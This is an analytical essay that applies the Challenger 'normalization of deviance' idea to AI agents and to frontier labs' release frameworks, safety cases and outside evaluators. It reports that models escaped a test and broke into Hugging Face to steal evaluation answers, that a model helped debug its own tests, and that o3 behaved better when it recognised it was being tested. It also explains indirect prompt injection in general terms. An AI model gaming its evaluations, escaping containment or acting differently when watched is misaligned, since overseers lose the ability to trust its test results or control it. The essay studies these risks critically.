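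The essay's main concern about AI is a case that the developer Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. Under time pressure, the company had used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate that same model. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could interfere with its own tests, and called this "a risk we are actively monitoring". The essay presents the case as an example of Vaughan's normalization of deviance. It proposes that a separate team verify any evaluation software that the model being evaluated has worked on, that outside evaluators get at least 60 business days, and that an independent body have the power to halt progress.

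One disclosed case does not establish a drift like the one Vaughan described, which developed over years of damaged seals. The booster's early leak check is a closer parallel. A joint could pass that check with a faulty O-ring, and a model that helps build its own test might also affect the result. That is a good reason for independent checks, whether or not Anthropic's standards are slipping.

The essay also oversimplifies the history of Apollo. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before any crew had flown the lunar module, partly because the module was late, although the essay says that NASA skipped no steps. The Soviets flew no crews for 18 months after a cosmonaut died on Soyuz 1 in 1967, although the essay says that they did not stop after their failures.

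In any case, Apollo's success is weak evidence that its testing was adequate. Eleven crews flew and none died in flight, which by the calculation used for the shuttle gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 24 percent on the risk of a fatal accident per flight. The shuttle had completed about twice as many flights without a death when *Challenger* launched. Inferring from the Moon landings that Apollo's testing was adequate treats success as proof of safety, which is the mistake the essay warns against.

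### Agents that have not failed yet

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to the everyday use of AI agents in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The programmer Simon Willison, who shared Rehberger's concern, quoted the essay's main argument that month in a piece with the same title (Willison, 2025).

Rehberger starts from the unreliability of language models. A model can respond differently to the same request, and it does not always follow its instructions. An attacker can make the problem worse through *indirect prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. The model may then follow them as if they came from its user. A cautious designer would therefore treat a model's output as untrusted and put a person or some other control between it and any important action.

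According to Rehberger, more and more systems let the model act anyway. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so vendors and their customers become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

NASA reasoned the same way when it cited safe flights as grounds for the next one, but it at least analysed the damage and held formal reviews. A company that gradually stops checking its agents may do neither, so the drift could be faster than NASA's and leave fewer records to re-examine.

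Willison uses "deviance" to mean ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards, whereas Vaughan used it to mean the joint's unexpected behaviour. Rehberger's argument also fits Vaughan's meaning. Models depart from their instructions, and people get used to it because the consequences have been small.

Agents have one advantage over the shuttle because they can go through many more trials. The shuttle's twenty-four earlier flights could not rule out a risk of 1 in 9. If an agent performed the same kind of task three million times without harm, the upper bound on its risk per task would be about one in a million, as long as conditions stayed the same. A record of past success can therefore become good evidence of safety for routine work.

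A record of harmless runs is poor evidence about attacks, because an attacker chooses the conditions. Millions of such runs may only mean that nobody has tried very hard. Relying on them resembles the Challenger launch at 31°F, when managers applied a record from warmer flights to conditions it did not cover. Attackers pose an added problem because, unlike cold weather, they search for weaknesses.

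### Willison's prediction

Willison responded to Rehberger by asking whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm that made headlines. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (January 2026), he predicted a "Challenger disaster" in the security of coding agents within a year. He included himself among the people who gave these agents almost unlimited control of their computers, and said he thought "oh, it's fine" each time his computer survived.

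He also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and that it had not happened. Each quiet period makes a warning of a rare disaster less persuasive even if the weakness remains, but it may also mean that the risk is smaller than the forecaster thought. Willison had demonstrations of the weakness, but no record of worsening damage comparable to the black grease and eroded rubber that Boisjoly could point to.

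His own habits changed as well. His earlier rule was not to commit code he could not explain. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, an essay on AI-assisted programming, compares that rule with his later admission that, as coding agents became more reliable, he had stopped reviewing every line they wrote, even for important software.

This looks like drift, but part of it may be sensible. The booster joint did not improve between 1981 and 1986, but coding agents have improved, and a person who checks a better tool less often may be learning from experience. Checking less is still risky, because review is also how programmers find out whether they can trust the tool. Someone who reads less of the code will find fewer faults in it, whether or not the code has improved.

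The premise that nothing serious had happened became outdated in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its most advanced models had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to their evaluation and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions.

Willison had predicted that an outsider would trick an agent, whereas these models followed a plan of their own during their developer's test. At the end of July he wrote that he had revisited his January predictions on a podcast, but he did not say whether this one had come true. The incident supports a broader form of Rehberger's warning, that past good behaviour is a poor reason to assume an agent will stay within its limits.

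### Drift or learning?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) give the fullest academic version of the argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare AI companies with the organisations behind *Challenger*, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms in these cases: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organisational structures that keep safety information from decision-makers, and weakened independent oversight. They argue that all four now operate at once in AI companies. As evidence, they cite safety researchers who left, saying their employers put products first, and safety policies that the companies write, apply and enforce themselves.

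Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. The full evidence for normalization usually appears only after a disaster. Departures and revised policies are consistent with both falling standards and organisations learning under difficult conditions. AI developers discuss their risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how such failures develop but not how often they occur.

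One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to follow the successive versions of each company's safety policy. A company that is learning should change its policy after new information about safety emerges, while one that is drifting should make the wording more permissive and change it after competitors' moves.

NASA's history suggests that this test could miss the problem. On paper, NASA became stricter about the booster joints between 1982 and 1985, but its waivers let the shuttle keep flying. Researchers would need to count the exceptions AI companies grant as well as the changes to their rules, but the companies may not publish the exceptions.

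### What a booster has that a model lacks

Deviance can only be judged against a standard. O-ring erosion clearly departed from the booster's design, but language models have no comparable specification. Barkett and colleagues accept that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal operation. They also write that the burden of proof in AI has shifted to those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. But NASA had long required proof of safety before that shift, while the young AI industry may never have required it.

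The most useful rule from *Challenger* is not to operate outside the tested range without positive evidence of safety, but this rule is harder to apply to AI. Engineers could test cold rubber on a bench, and because temperature is a single number, everyone on the teleconference could see that the launch would be outside the tested range. A new request to a language model may differ in many ways from the requests it was tested on, and no established theory predicts which differences matter.

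Other differences favour AI. Nobody could shut down a booster after ignition, but a company can usually withdraw or correct a model that runs on its own computers. This justifies accepting some faults that would be intolerable in a rocket. However, withdrawing or correcting a model does not undo actions an agent has already taken, or fix copies other people have downloaded. Some weaknesses also have no known fix. According to the notes to a 2026 podcast with Willison, published by Lenny's Newsletter, prompt injection is an unsolved problem and will probably lead to an AI "Challenger disaster".

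That phrase suggests a single shocking event, after which everyone agrees that something must change. The forum essay on Apollo reports that some industry leaders speak of needing an "AI Chernobyl" before governments will regulate properly. But harm from AI may be spread thinly over many people. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. No single patient's treatment would have revealed this, so people waiting for a single shocking event would have missed it.

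### Aviation and nuclear power instead

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) used *Challenger* to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it. He also listed ways AI differs. Boisjoly and his colleagues were warning about a system they knew in detail, whereas AI scientists were warning about future machines. NASA had institutions with the authority to judge the warning, although they failed. Seven people died on *Challenger*, while some researchers fear that AI could kill everyone.

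Price therefore took his safety standard from commercial aviation, which he estimated has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He suggested this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. The goal is reasonable, but a developer could not use a record of success to show that it had been met. By the same rule that applied to the shuttle, that would take about 30 million trials without a disaster, and a disaster would leave nobody to continue the trials. Developers would have to base the case for safety on an understanding of the system, which they lack.

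In *The Right Stuff for AI*, Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, uses aviation's test methods, rather than its accident rate, as a model for AI. Test crews begin with the conditions in which they are most confident, then move step by step towards the limits of the design. Their results determine what ordinary pilots may do. O'Connor wants developers to define a similar "envelope" of permitted uses for an AI system and to keep testing it as the system and its surroundings change. He concedes that the possible states of an AI are far harder to define than those of an aircraft, and that software companies tolerate more risk because they can fix faults quickly and their failures have rarely killed anyone.

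After the incidents of summer 2026, others looked to nuclear power for lessons. David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, argued in *The Atlantic* that the industry should copy the layered safeguards of nuclear plants and aviation (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). He called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before releases (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also recommended learning from the nuclear industry.

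These comparisons have the advantage of showing good practice, whereas *Challenger* mostly shows what to avoid. But layered safeguards protect people only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Cold stiffened both O-rings in *Challenger*'s booster joint. AI safeguards could have the same flaw if, for example, a developer used one model to check another that shared its weaknesses.

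## How AI developers decide a model is ready, 2023 to 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own rules for deciding when to release one. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions those abilities require. A *system card* is the report a company publishes with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic adopted its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It has revised the policy eight times since, and still listed the July 2026 version as current in December 2026.

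### Four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, based on what a model can do and how much people rely on it. For each threshold, the company lists its own plans separately from what it thinks every developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters, access controls, simulated attacks and security measures | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
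| Replacing the few experts who could design new weapons of this kind | The same protections, covering more uses | The same argument, holding even against well-funded groups |
| AI that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage | Published reports on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
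| Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument that covers hostile states, company insiders and the AI itself |

Anthropic does not promise to follow the right-hand column on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. As an exception, if it had a model past the last threshold and there was clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay development and release until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk.

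Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic dropped that approach in October 2024 because, it said, tests chosen beforehand could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and its best tests changed often. The difficulty is real, because a test that is hard for one model may be easy for the next. But dropping the approach meant giving up the kind of written pass criteria that the panel overseeing the redesigned shuttle booster had asked for.

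### Who signs

Anthropic sets out its reasoning in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers every model on public release and some stronger ones that only the company uses. It goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. They describe the threats, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining danger, and explain whether the benefits justify it.
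2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. Outside experts usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the staff's criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint some of the company's directors.
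5. Anthropic publishes the report with sensitive parts removed.

Anthropic can release a new model without waiting for the next Risk Report. If the model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of the model's risks.

The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. They must approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create the danger anyway. One of the two officers is also responsible for the company's commercial success, a combination that the US Navy's submarine programme avoids.

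OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covered biological and chemical weapons, AI that improves itself, and cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. A model with "High" capability needed safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needed them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, the company's leaders decided, and the board could reverse their decision. The advisory group was an extra stage of review, but in both companies the people who made the final decision also ran the business.

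### One model in two forms

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a report such as the 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June. The card covers tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, including one on virology, as well as alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), safeguards, possible model welfare and general abilities.

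Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains that Fable is for general use and has extra protections that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A developer can therefore respond to a worrying test result by restricting what the public can do with a model instead of withholding it entirely.

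The certificate that a Thiokol manager signed for *Challenger*'s booster motors did not mention the O-ring damage. A system card gives outsiders far more to examine than that certificate did. But the developer writes the card and publishes it with the model, so most readers see the evidence only after the release decision.

### Safety cases for AI

Developers can also write a safety case for an AI model, like the one for the Nimrod aircraft. The case can rest on what the model is unable to do, what it is not inclined to do, or safeguards that would stop it.

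Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three kinds of argument to assess whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

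The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. The use of experience with earlier models resembles NASA's reliance on earlier flights, though it is only one part of the case here. The four kinds of evidence would be much stronger together than separately if they were independent. But a model that behaved well only when people were watching could both pass the tests and mislead the staff who had worked with its predecessors.

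The report lists its own limitations, including that models may have more hidden ability than Anthropic believes and that their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow. Readers can therefore see where the argument might fail, which was much harder with a safety case that left out a dangerous hot-air duct. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but is not independent, because Claude is the family of models being assessed.

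### Legal duties before release

Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily. The frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. If they make a significant change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons for the change.

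In the EU, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks agree to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance and to go ahead only if a model stays within it. They must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, although the office can sometimes accept the full report shortly afterwards. They must also normally use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

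Neither system requires a regulator to certify a model before release, but governments have other powers. After a US export-control directive, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the date on their system card, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which archives the card.

### Is the tested model the released one?

Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and found little misaligned behaviour, about as much as in its earlier model Opus 4.8. It did not report a separate result for Fable 5 in its announcement. It explained that Fable 5's alignment would be similar because both use the same underlying model.

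That is a reasonable inference about tendencies that come from training, but people who use Fable also deal with its safeguards. On 11 June, two days after the date on the card, Anthropic changed the safeguard that limited Fable's help with developing advanced language models. In the new version, an Opus model took over when the safeguard was triggered. Anthropic recorded the change in the card and removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the old safeguard, calling the footnote no longer relevant. This was better than a silent correction because readers could see that the product had changed, but results from before 11 June did not describe exactly what people used afterwards.

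OpenAI has dealt with the same problem by giving outside testers more than one version of a model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the company said that assessors had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. Testers also need enough time to study the versions they receive. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had less time with o3 than with an earlier model. METR thought that more effort might have drawn better performance out of o3, so its tests may have understated what the model could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

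Even a thorough test of the final version can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in that summer did their damage during development, long before any test of a finished product. A developer may use a model inside the company well before releasing it, whereas a booster is harmless until it is lit. Anthropic's policy partly covers this internal use. Once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, the policy requires an analysis within 30 days, but the model can be in use during that time.

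### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model is harder to test under the conditions of actual use than a rocket booster, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, trained o3 to avoid covertly breaking rules. In their tests, its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model broke fewer rules when its written reasoning showed that it thought it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at spotting tests, in which case the improvement would be smaller in ordinary use.

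OpenAI has responded by allowing more study of the problem. Apollo Research will examine OpenAI's models during training and internal use as well as in formal evaluations, under an agreement described in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will study whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, and whether researchers could detect the reasoning behind it. Observing models at real work is less artificial than testing them, though a model may also suspect that someone is monitoring it.

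Anthropic accepts that this problem limits its own evidence. It acknowledges in its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and states in its policy that it cannot make guarantees about technology that may learn to "detect and manipulate testing". A good test result is therefore like a cold O-ring test in a rig whose gap did not widen. It is evidence about the rig, but how much it shows about flight depends on the unmeasured difference between the two.

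### Thresholds that move

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. By May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed for the required safeguards not being ready, and committed the company to reducing the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The February 2026 rewrite removed the general promise to reduce risk to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did.

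Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked in the policy, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both descriptions can be accurate. A company may have good reasons to abandon a promise, but if it can do so when the promise becomes burdensome, outsiders should not treat the promise as a firm limit.

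The threshold for automated research shows why exact wording matters. In July 2026 Anthropic revised it to make clear that a model crosses it only if progress speeds up to roughly double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. A model would not cross it if AI tools did much of the work but the overall rate of progress stayed the same. Anthropic said that it wanted to detect runaway self-improvement, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

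Four months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. This does not settle whether Anthropic has reached its threshold, because METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks and the policy refers to capabilities overall. But the central estimate is so close to the threshold that the answer may depend on how Anthropic interprets its own definition. If Anthropic has reached it, outside review becomes compulsory for any Risk Report with significant redactions.

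The board must approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes. Marshall's managers never gave their superiors anything comparable for the booster's launch constraint. The July revision did narrow the group that must be shown complete Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

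Exceptions in daily practice are harder to track than changes to a document. Anthropic's policy requires it to track noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described and report them, usually in the next Risk Report. One such lapse became public in 2026, when The Next Web described it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about the company's risk reporting.

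### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wanted outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It said evaluators need, among other things, expertise in how tests can mislead and financial independence from the company they assess.

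EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, for the French technology site Clubic, that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

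In March, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, working from an unredacted copy and other material the company supplied. METR's later study of the pace of progress went far beyond reviewing documents. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data.

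In the published study, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked for the full text. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, writing that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that keeping the material from the public was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

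Some critics doubt that METR is independent at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR itself discloses the social ties, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also states that it takes no payment for this work, though it accepts access and free use of models. Taking no payment removes one motive for leniency, but METR may have another, because it needs a company's permission to keep its access.

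Anthropic answers that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify but do not replace it. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar arrangement with the consulting firm, acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

OpenAI made its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and described the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. The four assessors get less than general access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information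 and ask for delays. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

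These evaluators have better access than the adviser on the Nimrod's safety case seems to have used, and they can publish their findings. But unlike the Navy's reviewers, none of them can refuse certification. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to confirm or disprove in public. It warns that this may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

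### Who has to prove what

Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry bear the burden of proof and make a strong argument for safety. Its binding commitments are weaker. In most circumstances, they require the company to assess the risk, publish its reasoning and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. The policy gives outsiders no way to stop the release if they find the argument unconvincing.

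The evidence can also be thin when a developer does make a case. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and therefore posed very little risk of automating research. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed where its limits were. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They knew the model from working with it, but they were a small group judging their own employer's product. Anthropic had acknowledged in 2024 that the science of evaluation was too immature to say exactly how far a model should stay from a threshold, an uncertainty that would have been a reason to wait under NASA's old rule.

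When in doubt, the company has sometimes chosen the more cautious conclusion. The Next Web reported that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models after several incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating of "very low". When NASA had doubts about O-ring damage, it tended to choose the less cautious conclusion.

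Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article's more than two dozen sources described models that were very difficult to contain or control in internal tests, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

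OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Because the sources were anonymous, readers cannot tell how many employees held these views or what evidence they had seen. But the views reached the public before any release, whereas in 1986 the shuttle's senior managers did not learn of the engineers' objections until after the accident.

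Six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Under such laws a developer could not drop its safeguards by rewriting its own policy.

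Under the pause, missing evidence of safety is a reason to wait. The pause applies only to general release and does not cover Anthropic's internal use of its strongest models, although a company spokesperson had told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".
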